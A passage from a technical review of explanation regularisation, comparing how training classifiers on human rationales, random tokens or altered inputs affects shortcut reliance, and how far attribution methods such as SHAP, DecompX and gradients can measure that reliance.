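| Mean absolute error | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Mean squared error | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Order loss | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Classifiers trained to attend to human rationales averaged 0.77 on unmodified reviews, compared with 0.60 for those trained to attend to random tokens. The random tokens never included exclamation or question marks, so moving attention away from the planted punctuation wasn't enough. The classifier also had to learn which words to attend to instead. With order loss, however, random tokens helped just as much as human rationales.

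The guided classifiers still relied on the shortcut, though. Their best score on reversed reviews was 0.27, which is worse than guessing. The best was 0.07 with half the training reviews changed, and 0.01 with three quarters changed. The classifier that scored 0.83 on unmodified reviews still followed the punctuation almost every time the punctuation pointed to the wrong label. BERT seems to have learned from the rationales to use other evidence when the planted punctuation was missing, but not to favour that evidence over the punctuation when the two conflicted.

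Herrewijnen and colleagues varied λ between 0 and about 150, with half the reviews changed. When they trained with human rationales, scores on reversed reviews rose clearly at high values of λ. This is further evidence that the content of the rationales mattered. It also suggests that the λ used in the main runs, which they chose by classification performance, was too low to counter the shortcut.

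Without guidance, DeBERTa was less susceptible, scoring 0.51 on reversed reviews when 25 per cent of the training reviews were changed and 0.05 when 75 per cent were. Guidance using mean absolute error raised these scores to 0.73 and 0.37 with human rationales, and to 0.52 and 0.20 with random tokens. These differences are uncertain because results varied widely across the three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.24 or more for most of the scores at the 25 per cent level.

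When three quarters of the reviews were modified, regularising BERT with squared error and human rationales raised F1 on unmodified reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, but the AUC of the SHAP scores rose only from 54 to 55 per cent. One reason may be that AUC is a poor measure of reliance on a few tokens. In a review with 33 marked tokens and 456 others, 20 of them planted punctuation marks, moving all 20 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would raise the AUC by only 20/456, or about 4 points. A nearly constant AUC therefore doesn't prove that the model still relies on the same tokens.

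### Do more informative rationales help more?

If classifiers learn from the content of rationales, better rationales should bring larger gains. Kamp and colleagues tested this in November 2025 with 14 versions of six tasks and four networks of similar size. BERT and ModernBERT process text in both directions, while Pythia and GPT-Neo process it only from left to right. The explanation loss compared last-layer attention with the rationale. The table gives the F1 of the guided classifier divided by that of the ordinary one, averaged over three runs, so 1.14 means a gain of 14 per cent.

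| Task | BERT | ModernBERT | Pythia | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising arguments, familiar topics | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Recognising arguments, new topics | 1.14 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech, words marked by anyone | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Hate speech, words marked by everyone | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| Natural language inference | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

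In the remaining eight versions, the task was to decide whether a sentence contained a certain kind of phrase or name, and the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.05. Large gains were rare, and no task produced them in all four networks. ModernBERT's 22 per cent gain on hate speech started from an F1 of 0.50, well below the 0.66 that BERT reached without guidance.

Kamp and colleagues measured informativeness with sufficiency, the fall in the probability of the correct label when only the rationale remains. A small fall should mean that the rationale contains most of the evidence. For BERT, tasks with smaller falls tended to show larger gains (correlation −0.49), but with only six tasks this could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The correlations for the other networks were weak or absent.

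Within tasks, the pattern was the opposite of what they expected. On arguments about new topics, the guided BERT correctly classified 95 per cent of the texts in the tenth with the largest falls, but only 33 per cent in the tenth with the smallest. They take this as a sign that sufficiency reflects how the rationale interacts with its context. But part of the pattern follows from the definition of sufficiency. With two labels, the correct label's probability can fall by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 on the full text, which means the classifier was right. The result therefore shows only that sufficiency is a poor way to identify useful rationales, not that informative rationales are unhelpful.

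The two hate speech versions allow a more direct comparison. For all four networks, marking every word that anyone chose worked at least as well as marking only the words that everyone chose. The disputed words may contain useful evidence, as Kamp and colleagues suggest. But there was no control using random words, so the benefit could also come from marking more words.

### Which explanation fits best?

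For small training sets without a strong shortcut, the best-supported explanation is that the added loss delays overfitting. This explains why random tokens helped and why the gains on unfamiliar reviews disappeared when BERT had all the film reviews. It also fits Stacey and colleagues' result. Overfitting should be a smaller problem with a training set as large as theirs, so a shuffled target could do little good and might do harm. Human rationales still produced a small gain there, which suggests that their content has some effect of its own.

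Fewer bad runs are probably part of the same effect. With 500 film reviews, BERT's F1 without guidance had a standard deviation of 0.16 across three seeds, so at least one run must have gone badly. Guidance with a mean squared error loss reduced this to 0.02 with human rationales and 0.07 with random tokens. The spread between seeds in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments also fits this explanation. But guidance doesn't reliably stabilise training. Kamp and colleagues found that it made predictions more alike across seeds in 10 of 14 cases for BERT and 8 of 14 for Pythia.

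Neither explanation accounts for the results with planted punctuation, where human rationales beat random tokens by 17 points on average. The content of a rationale seems to matter most when an easy shortcut would otherwise keep the classifier from learning to use relevant words. This might also explain BERT's 14 per cent gain on arguments about new topics, since the vocabulary of the training topics is a natural shortcut for that task. Kamp and colleagues didn't train on random words, so their results can't confirm that explanation.

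## Is it better to change the training inputs than to train the explanation?

In the random-word experiments, human rationales had a clear advantage only when a planted shortcut competed with the marked evidence, and even then BERT kept following the planted punctuation when it pointed to the wrong label. The marks seem to contain useful information, but a loss on attribution scores may be a poor way to convey it. Researchers can instead use the marks to build new training inputs. From "I hate this movie", they can keep only "hate" and the label "negative", or blank out "hate" and require the classifier to be unsure. Zaidan and colleagues used deletions in a similar way in 2007. These requirements apply to the prediction, so a classifier can't meet them just by changing its attribution scores.

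### Four training objectives

*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) used the marks in both ways to train networks that answer questions about pictures. It was a response to the finding that random image regions worked as well as relevant ones in this task. It adds four objectives to the ordinary classification loss. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) later tested each objective separately, and the table uses the formulas from that paper.

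The figures are for the invented classifier that relies on "movie". Its attribution scores for the four words are 0.10, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.45. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 when the input is only "hate", and 0.95 when "hate" is missing. In the formulas, *a* is a token's attribution score and *m* is 1 for marked tokens and 0 for the others.

| Objective | Requirement | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
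| Sufficiency | predict the label from the marked evidence alone | cross-entropy on the reduced input | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty | be unsure when the marked evidence is missing | KL divergence from equal probabilities | 0.49 |
| Invariance | have no attribution outside the marks | $\sum_t a_t(1-m_t)$ | 0.70 |
| Alignment | have attributions that match the marks | $1-\cos(a,m)$ | 0.47 |

The sufficiency and uncertainty objectives change the input, while invariance and alignment (which Ying and colleagues call plausibility) constrain the attribution scores. Suppose training moved all the attribution to "hate" but the classifier still relied on "movie". The invariance and alignment losses would fall to zero, while sufficiency and uncertainty would stay at 0.69 and 0.49. To reduce those two, the classifier has to learn that "hate" is negative and stop treating "movie" as evidence when "hate" is missing.

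Even changing the training inputs doesn't guarantee how the classifier will treat a complete review. Training for sufficiency teaches it to use "hate" when no other words are available, but it may still rely on "movie" when both are present. Training for uncertainty makes this less likely, but a large network could learn to treat texts with blanks differently from ordinary ones.

Ying and colleagues report that the combined method improved accuracy on both in-domain and out-of-domain data, beating strong baselines. They also argue that plausible explanations go with better predictions only when the explanations are also faithful. This makes sense, because moving an unfaithful attribution to the right place may not change what the prediction depends on. However, their main result combines all four objectives, so we can't tell from it how much the attribution objectives contributed.

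### Clothing on photographic backgrounds

Dembinsky and colleagues built an image dataset in which they controlled both the evidence and the shortcut. They took clothing images from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection with ten classes, resized and rotated them, and placed each at a random position on a photograph from another collection, CIFAR-10. The network had to identify the item of clothing. They used the item's outline as the rationale.

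They planted three kinds of shortcut, each in its own version of the dataset:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner, whose colour indicated the class
- a background photograph whose subject indicated the class
- a colour tint over the whole image, which indicated the class

The shortcut matched the correct class in 50, 80 or 95 per cent of the training images, depending on the version of the dataset. A clean version had no shortcut. Each version had 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000 images each. In one test set, the shortcut was as reliable as in training. In the other, called the shifted test, the shortcut was random, so it matched the correct class 10 per cent of the time.

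The researchers trained ResNet18, a convolutional network, from scratch, and fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT), which processes patches of an image much as BERT processes tokens. For invariance and alignment, they used the plain input gradient as the guided attribution method. They ran each objective at five values of λ between 0.05 and 1, with five random seeds per value, and compared the median results with ten runs of ordinary training.

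They then measured the networks' accuracy on the shifted test, their reliance on the clothing or the shortcut, and the plausibility and faithfulness of their attributions. Most text studies had measured only one or two of these.

### Input changes brought the larger gains

Ordinary training produced networks that used the shortcuts. As a shortcut became more reliable in training, accuracy rose on the matching test and fell on the shifted one, most steeply for the corner square and the tint.

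The input-based objectives raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, and the attribution-based ones by at most 1.6. Nearly all the benefit of changing the inputs came from the sufficiency objective, since the uncertainty objective rarely helped. Sufficiency worked best against the corner square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. None of the objectives helped noticeably on clean data, and the gains were small when the shortcut was weak, as one would expect if the benefit comes from removing the shortcut.

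Gains on the shifted test sometimes came with losses on the matching test. These losses aren't necessarily a failure, because a network that ignores the corner square lacks an easy source of correct answers when the square is reliable.

Sufficiency was less effective against the tint. Its training images keep the clothing and replace everything else with the average colour of the dataset, which removes a corner square completely. But a tinted shirt keeps its tint, so the network can still use it to predict the class. Constraining attributions can't rule this out either, because even if every attribution score lies on the shirt, the network may be using the shirt's shape or its colour. Invariance and alignment were more competitive with sufficiency here, but their gains were small and inconsistent.

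Text has similar shortcuts. Suppose unhappy reviewers write in short sentences, or in a particular dialect. The words marked in their reviews may reflect the same habits, so keeping only those words wouldn't remove the shortcut.

Combining all four objectives didn't produce the sum of their separate gains. The combination helped in some cases with the corner square but often lost more accuracy on the matching test. Dembinsky and colleagues tuned each objective's weight separately rather than together, so they may have underestimated how well the combination can work.

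### How the choice of λ affects the comparison

Dembinsky and colleagues write in their main text that they chose λ by accuracy on the shifted test, which they also used to report their main results. An appendix describes tuning on the validation set instead. If the main text is correct, the reported gains are somewhat too high, because the best of five attempts would often beat ordinary training by chance even if the objective had no effect. Part of the 1.6 points could come from this selection.

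This choice makes the weak result for attribution training more convincing. In the text studies, researchers chose λ by performance on familiar data, which favours values too small to counter a shortcut. Here the attribution objectives used the λ that performed best on data where the shortcut no longer worked, and they still gained little. A developer usually couldn't choose λ this way, because it requires labelled data of that kind.

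The range of λ may still have been too narrow. At the start of the search, the invariance loss was typically between 1% and 100% of the classification loss. With λ no higher than 1, the invariance loss could have had little weight, particularly in the ViT. The researchers consider the range sufficient because even small values changed the attributions and larger ones added little. But attributions can change well before what the model relies on does. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, DecompX's scores rose clearly only under a strict bound on a global method.

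### Testing with only the clothing or only the shortcut

A gain on the shifted test suggests that a network relies less on the shortcut, but Dembinsky and colleagues also tested this directly. They showed each trained network two kinds of artificial image. The first kind kept only the clothing, on a plain background in the dataset's average colour. The second kept only the shortcut: the corner square on a plain background, the photograph with the clothing's area filled in, or a plain tinted image. The shortcut in the second kind always indicated the correct class, so a network that relied on it completely could score 100 per cent.

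They subtracted one accuracy from the other to get a foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing only}} - A_{\text{shortcut only}}$$

Suppose a network identifies 40 per cent of the items from the clothing alone and 90 per cent from the square alone. Its preference is −50 points. If training raises the first figure to 70 and lowers the second to 50, the preference becomes +20. The researchers also reported both accuracies, because the preference would improve even if the network only got worse at using the square and no better at recognising clothes.

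With ordinary training, ResNet18 relied mainly on the corner square at every level of correlation, even when the square was right only half the time. When the shortcut was a background or tint, the model relied mainly on the clothing if the shortcut was weak, and more on the shortcut as its reliability increased. Sufficiency shifted reliance towards the clothing most consistently, especially for the corner square and for strongly correlated backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller, less systematic effects. Uncertainty sometimes reduced accuracy on the shortcut alone, but often reduced accuracy on the clothing too.

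This is much better evidence about reliance than attribution scores are, but the test favours sufficiency because the clothing-only images are made in the same way as the images that sufficiency adds to the training data. A network trained on such images should classify them better even if it relies no more on the clothing in a complete picture. Networks trained with the other objectives did not see such images during training. Better accuracy on the shifted test is stronger support for sufficiency, because those images are complete and the shortcut in them is no longer useful.

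The two tests make a good case that changing the inputs works better than training the explanation when the shortcut lies outside the marked evidence, but only for small artificial images with exact outlines. Evidence is harder to separate in text, because keeping only "bad" from "not bad" reverses the meaning, and annotators often leave relevant words unmarked.

### Plausible attributions without much change in behaviour

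The attribution objectives did change attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues measured plausibility mainly by importance mass, the share of the total attribution that lies on the clothing. Invariance and alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, although they did little to improve accuracy. Sufficiency raised importance mass only modestly.

The researchers checked how far the improvement extended across six attribution methods. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, improved in much the same way as the gradient that the loss had trained. SHAP, LIME and occlusion, which hides one region at a time, are perturbation methods and so less closely related to that gradient. Their improvements were smaller and less consistent. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where training top-layer attention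 barely changed DecompX scores. Agreement between several gradient methods is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed what it relies on.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) had reached a similar conclusion in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, using masks drawn around relevant image features. Training with the masks improved accuracy when the training and test images differed, and the size of the improvement depended on how severe the difference was. But the networks whose attributions moved closest to the expert-marked features did not reliably generalise best. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image. The tint is an example, since no mask can separate it from the clothing.

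Faithfulness followed neither accuracy nor plausibility. To measure it, Dembinsky and colleagues removed parts of an image step by step, once starting with the highest attribution scores and once starting with the lowest. At step *i*, *M* is 1 if the network still makes its original prediction after losing the highest-scoring parts, and *L* is 1 if it does so after losing the lowest-scoring parts:

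$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \left(1-\frac{i-1}{n}\right)^3$$

The score is high if removing the top-scoring parts soon changes the prediction but removing the others doesn't. The weight *w* starts at 1 and shrinks quickly over the *n* steps, so early steps count most.

For ResNet18, sufficiency often lowered the faithfulness score. When backgrounds matched the class 95 per cent of the time, it improved accuracy on the shifted test and increased the preference for clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. The combined objectives had a similar effect on the score with the most reliable corner square, even though accuracy, reliance and plausibility all improved. Dembinsky and colleagues think the training shifted the attributions towards the clothing more than it shifted the network's actual reliance.

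Another possible reason is that sufficiency trains the network on images with large areas replaced by the average colour, and the faithfulness test uses the same replacement. A network trained on such images may keep its prediction for longer, whatever the attributions highlight. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of the test that added random noise instead gave similar overall results.

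A high faithfulness score isn't always a good sign either, since an explanation that highlights the corner square is faithful if the network relies on the square.

The ViT results led to the same general conclusions, though the model was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve. Dembinsky and colleagues had no control with random masks, so some of the gains from sufficiency could come from seeing more varied training images. They don't reject attribution training altogether, and point to work on detecting cracks in materials, where the target came from the physical stress around the crack tip instead of a person's judgement.

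### Passing only selected words to the classifier

Researchers working with text can restrict the input after training as well as during it. In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks some of the words in the text, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. If the selector picks only "hate" from "I hate this movie", the classifier receives only that word. The selected words serve as the explanation.

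Passing only selected words to the classifier guarantees more than explanation regularisation does, because the classifier can't use an unselected word directly. The guarantee holds only if the selector passes on the words themselves. If the selector passes on vectors from a network that has already read the whole review, the vector at "hate" may contain information from "movie".

The selector's choice of words can also carry information. Suppose it picks "hate" when a review contains "movie", and "I" when it contains "film". The classifier can learn that "hate" means negative and "I" means positive, so its label depends entirely on whether the review contains "movie" or "film", even though it sees neither word. Training the selector on human rationales makes this kind of code harder to use, because people rarely mark "I". But if a review has several marked words, the selector can still send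 a signal through its choice of which to leave out. Dembinsky and colleagues cite earlier work on text rationales for the general point that a predictor may still use unintended evidence when its visible explanation is constrained.

Joint rationale prediction trains one network to predict both the label and the human marks. If the label prediction has access to the whole text, this training doesn't guarantee that it relies on the marked words. The network could mark "hate" correctly but use "movie" to predict the label. Learning to mark words may still help the network recognise relevant ones.

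Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained rationale selection and classification together, so that the predicted rationale determined what the classifier could use. They found that matching the human marks as accurately as possible wasn't necessarily the best way to improve classification, and that some human rationales don't contain enough information to predict the label. They adjusted the training to allow for this and improved accuracy on three datasets, including by 3 per cent on MultiRC, a reading comprehension task. These findings fit the loss of accuracy that Ferreira and colleagues saw under strict guidance, which largely kept classifiers from using unmarked evidence.

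### Better masks for guiding attention

Recent attempts to make supervision change behaviour have mostly used images, and some of their tests measure reliance more directly than others. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to concentrate their attention inside an object's outline. Attention here means a heat map from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based attribution method, not a transformer's attention weights. The explanation loss is the average attention outside the outline minus the average attention inside it.

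One study compared accurate outlines with rough regions generated by CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, across 18 combinations of six networks and three datasets. On pictures of pets, the overlap between ResNet's heat map and the animal was 67.1 per cent with accurate outlines and 2.5 per cent with rough regions. Accuracy was about the same overall, and was higher with accurate outlines than with rough regions in nine of the 18 combinations. It was higher with accurate outlines than with ordinary training in 16.

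The rough regions therefore worked somewhat like a random-word control. With them, the heat maps fell almost entirely outside the object, yet the networks classified about as well, so closer attention to the object is unlikely to explain most of the gain over ordinary training.

Hundal and colleagues also removed pixels in the order given by each network's heat map. Confidence fell faster with accurate outlines than with the rough regions, and the area under the removal curve was 39 per cent smaller. This suggests that the new heat maps better identify what the networks use. But each network lost different pixels, so, like the deletion tests on hate speech classifiers, the comparison can't show that the networks' reliance changed.

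### Aligning attention in a search system

A text study had a less favourable result for accuracy. *Beyond Topical Similarity* (Vargas, Valem and colleagues, 2026) trained a system to find the passage in a clinical trial report that answers a question. The system turns the question and each passage into vectors and ranks the passages by similarity to the question. An explanation loss guided top-layer attention towards words that experts had marked as evidence, with more weight on nouns and verbs than on words such as "the".

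| λ | Correct evidence ranked first (Recall@1) | Agreement with marks (token F1) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.524 | 0.106 | 0.207 |
| 0.01 | 0.190 | 0.529 | 0.117 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.175 | 0.528 | 0.111 | 0.094 |

Sufficiency here is the earlier deletion measure applied to the similarity score, not the training objective of the same name. It improved clearly, so the highlighted words alone came closer to reproducing the original score, but retrieval got worse as λ increased. Vargas and colleagues take the results as support for the idea that human rationales can make attention more faithful. However, the highlighted words' agreement with the experts' marks hardly changed, so the results are weak evidence that the system relied more on the experts' words. The results also come from one dataset and one random seed.

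The form of the loss may explain why agreement barely changed. According to the paper's formulas, the training applies softmax to attention weights that already lie between 0 and 1. In a passage of 128 tokens, even a token with all the attention would receive only about 2 per cent after the softmax, so moving attention to the marked words would reduce the loss only slightly.

### Penalising predictions from the background

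Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, proposed a method that comes between training the explanation and changing the inputs. It divides an image into 50 regions and searches for a small set that supports the prediction. The score of a set *S* for the correct class *y* is:

$$F(S) = p(y\mid \text{only } S) + 1 - p(y\mid \text{without } S)$$

If the most important region lies outside the object, the loss lowers that region's score. Suppose a patch of grass alone gives "cow" a probability of 0.6, and removing it reduces the probability to 0.3. The score is 0.6 + 1 − 0.3, or 1.3. To lower it, the network has to give "cow" a lower probability when the image shows only the grass, or a higher one when the grass is removed. A second loss penalises the additional support from lower-ranked background regions. The search determines where the penalties apply, but the penalties act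 on the network's predictions for altered images.

Two control methods used the same object outlines but changed only the training images. One sometimes replaced the background with a plain colour, and the other placed objects on backgrounds from other images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain background | Swapped background | Region penalties |
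|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench, CLIP | 61.6 | 64.4 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Saliency-Bench, ViT | 53.8 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 58.1 |
| Saliency-Bench, ResNet-101 | 41.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| ImageNet-S, CLIP | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.6 | 79.8 |
| ImageNet-S, ViT | 79.1 | 76.9 | 74.9 | 79.4 |
| ImageNet-S, ResNet-101 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

The region penalties had the highest average, at 68.6 per cent compared with 67.6 and 67.4 for the input-based controls, but each approach did better in three of the six comparisons. On Saliency-Bench, simple input changes gave about the same gains as the penalties. On ImageNet-S, the input changes lowered the ViT's accuracy, possibly because backgrounds are useful evidence in ordinary photographs. All the test images came from the same source as the training images, so the comparison doesn't show which approach would do better once a shortcut stopped working.

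*Where Not to Learn* also checks whether attributions calculated with other methods fall on the object. In five of six cases, they did so more often than after ordinary fine-tuning. The paper states that this doesn't prove causal reliance.

They also tried the method on an AI agent that taps buttons on a phone screen. The success rate was 84.6 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 86.2 when training hid or blurred parts of the screen outside the target button, and 89.2 with the region penalties. These percentages fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case the agents succeeded at 55, 56 and 58. With one training run each, such differences are weak evidence of which method is better.

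### Hiding evidence the model already uses

In *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed the inputs without any human marks. Their method finds the regions whose removal pushes a network towards a competing class, for instance from goose to coot. It then weakens those regions with blurred or averaged content and trains the network to still give the original label. If a network recognises a bird only by its head, it should learn to use the neck and wings as well.

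Unlike the uncertainty objective, which removes all the marked evidence and asks for an uncertain answer, this method should leave enough evidence for a confident one. It also cannot distinguish good evidence from bad. Hiding the grass may help if the network relies on it to recognise cows, but if the network already relies on the cow, hiding part of the cow could lead it to use the grass.

The tests measured accuracy on ordinary images, drawings, artistic versions and images with added noise, but didn't measure reliance directly. With a CLIP network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy on artistic versions rose from 31.6 to 49.7 per cent. Most of this gain came from the mixture of fillings that the method used for the hidden regions, since accuracy was only 34.8 per cent without it. The researchers didn't test that mixture on randomly chosen regions, so finding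 the evidence that the network used may have contributed little to the gain.

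## How far can attribution methods settle the question?

Dembinsky and colleagues tested reliance by showing a network only the clothing or only the shortcut. Text is harder to separate in this way, so the main evidence that guided attention leaves a classifier's reliance unchanged comes from attribution methods that the loss didn't train. When Ferreira and colleagues guided top-layer attention, the plausibility AUC of DecompX with the classification head stayed at 58 per cent. Either the classifiers relied on the same words as before, or DecompX failed to detect the change.

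DecompX can detect large changes, since its AUC rose by 18 points under a strict bound on rollout. But AUC barely changes when only one or two tokens move in the ranking, as with the planted punctuation. Consider SST snippets of 25 tokens, nine of them marked. If training moved a shortcut from the top of the ranking to the bottom in one snippet in five, the average AUC would rise by about 1.3 points, less than the standard deviation between seeds.

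A higher score is ambiguous too, because ALTI combines layers much as rollout does, and DecompX uses the same attention weights. The networks that Ferreira and colleagues trained on the rollout loss alone, without sentiment labels, had about the same DecompX AUC as the constrained classifiers. The marked words may well have determined these networks' outputs, but the networks had never learned to classify sentiment. A high AUC therefore doesn't show that a classifier uses the marked words as evidence of sentiment.

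Ferreira and colleagues also ran their deletion tests only on classifiers trained without rationales. A method that is faithful to an ordinary classifier may be less faithful to a guided one, because the loss has altered some of the quantities the method uses.

### Tests with planted evidence

Researchers can check an attribution method more strictly on a classifier whose evidence they already know. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built such classifiers because existing methods often disagreed. For one film review snippet and one BERT classifier, "eastwood" had the highest score, the lowest or one in between, depending on the method. Their test works like this:

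1. Invent tokens that appear nowhere in the data, and a rule that links them to the labels. In the simplest version, one token means positive and another means negative. In a harder version, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to the rule. The copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
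3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. BERT averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy after training on the enlarged data and 50 per cent after training on the original. Only the planted tokens predict the label in these texts, so the first classifier must be using them.
5. Check whether the attribution method ranks the planted tokens at the top.

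For BERT classifiers, the table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked first, or in the top two when two were planted. In a 20-token snippet, a random ranking would put a single planted token first about 5 per cent of the time.

| Method | SST, single token | SST, ordered pair | IMDB, single token | IMDB, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
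| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The length of the gradient, a simple measure that ignores whether a word counts for or against the label, was best at finding the planted tokens. Averaging the numbers in the same gradient found them less than half the time. The ranking of methods depended on the network. In a recurrent network, input times gradient found every single-token shortcut, while the length of the gradient found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests.

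These results weaken some of the evidence about guided classifiers. Ferreira and colleagues found that guiding attention left the AUC of input times gradient almost unchanged. If the method often misses the only word that matters, an unchanged score is weak evidence of unchanged reliance. The figures may not apply exactly to their study, because they ignored the sign of the scores. Bastings and colleagues didn't test ALTI or DecompX, so their results neither support nor undermine the methods that matter most in Ferreira and colleagues' study.

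Finding an invented token that fully determines the label is also easier than measuring partial reliance on a familiar word. A method that passes this easier test may therefore still fail on "hate" and "movie", though one that fails it deserves little trust. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the person using the explanation doesn't know what the shortcut is. They trained image networks that verifiably relied on planted artefacts, then tested three kinds of explanation, including feature attribution. The explanations were ineffective at revealing unknown artefacts, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a network relied on an artefact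 when it didn't, so highlighting doesn't prove reliance on a shortcut any more than it does on a rationale. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

### Why deleting words distorts the scores

Deletion tests don't require a planted shortcut, but they measure predictions on texts unlike those in the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, describe an extreme hypothetical case in which BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a test replaces each word with BERT's mask symbol. Every altered input is then just that symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment training data.

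Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 when the input contains "hate" and 0.60 when the symbol replaces it. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35. Training with another random seed might produce a classifier that treats "hate" identically but gives "negative" a probability of 0.30 with the symbol, which would raise comprehensiveness to 0.65.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey a different kind of information from what people expect. People expect the scores to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, not chance differences in its starting weights. The same problem affects sufficiency tests, which keep only a few words. The classifier might be unsure about a strange fragment, making an informative rationale look insufficient, or very confident about it, making a poor rationale look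 sufficient.

Test results also depend on how the test removes tokens. Hase and colleagues removed random tokens from texts in five ways and measured accuracy. For BERT on SST, replacing the tokens' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask symbol. The mask symbol and a method that blocks attention to the removed tokens lowered accuracy the least.

Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, familiarises the classifier with altered texts during training. The classifier learns from each complete text and from a copy that keeps a random 5 to 50 per cent of the tokens, with the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on altered texts improved by up to 22.9 points.

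The deletion scores changed considerably after Counterfactual Training. Hase and colleagues searched random sets of words for the ones with the best scores. On SNLI, the best sufficiency score they found, where lower is better, rose from −1.5 to 15.4 percentage points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the best comprehensiveness score fell from 55.8 to 31.6. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these measures too easy to satisfy, because it is easier to find sets of words that push the classifier's confidence close to 0 or 1.

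The remedy may also change what the classifier relies on. If the training copy of "I hate this movie" keeps only "this movie" but still has the label "negative", the classifier may learn to treat "movie" as negative. That could strengthen a shortcut and lower comprehensiveness, because the classifier would have learned to predict the label without "hate". Applying the remedy to both guided and unguided classifiers would make the comparison fairer, but the results would describe classifiers trained this way, not the original ones.

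### A mathematical limit

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail even when they are calculated perfectly. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

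The earlier function rises to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2, with a baseline of 0, a complete method must give *x* an attribution of 1, although a slight change in *x* has no effect on the output. If a function instead rises to 1 at *x* = 1 and then falls steadily, reaching 0 at *x* = 2, the attribution at *x* = 2 must be 0, although a slight change in *x* does affect the output. Both attributions correctly describe the change from the baseline, but neither indicates the effect of a slight change in *x*.

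The theorem generalises this. Suppose someone uses only an attribution to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature near a particular input. Sensitivity is the chance of correctly detecting a response, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding none, each for the least favourable model. Then:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

If the procedure detects a response at least 90 per cent of the time for every model that has one, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time for some models that don't. Tossing a coin is right 50 per cent of the time for both kinds of model, so the attribution provides no guarantee better than guessing.

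The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside this neighbourhood. It also assumes that the possible models include some that show the behaviours being compared near the input and are simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such models. In a purely linear model, by contrast, most attribution methods work correctly.

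A worst-case theorem doesn't show how well the methods work on the networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients identified the features that affected the output about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods, such as the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data but not on images. In theory, the gradient reliably identifies these features when the changes to the input are small enough.

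Deleting "hate" isn't a small change, and a word that can only be present or absent doesn't fit the proof's assumptions. Still, SHAP failed similarly on "not bad", giving "bad" a score of zero although the prediction depended on it. This is another reason not to conclude from SHAP's nearly constant AUC in the planted-punctuation experiment that reliance was unchanged.

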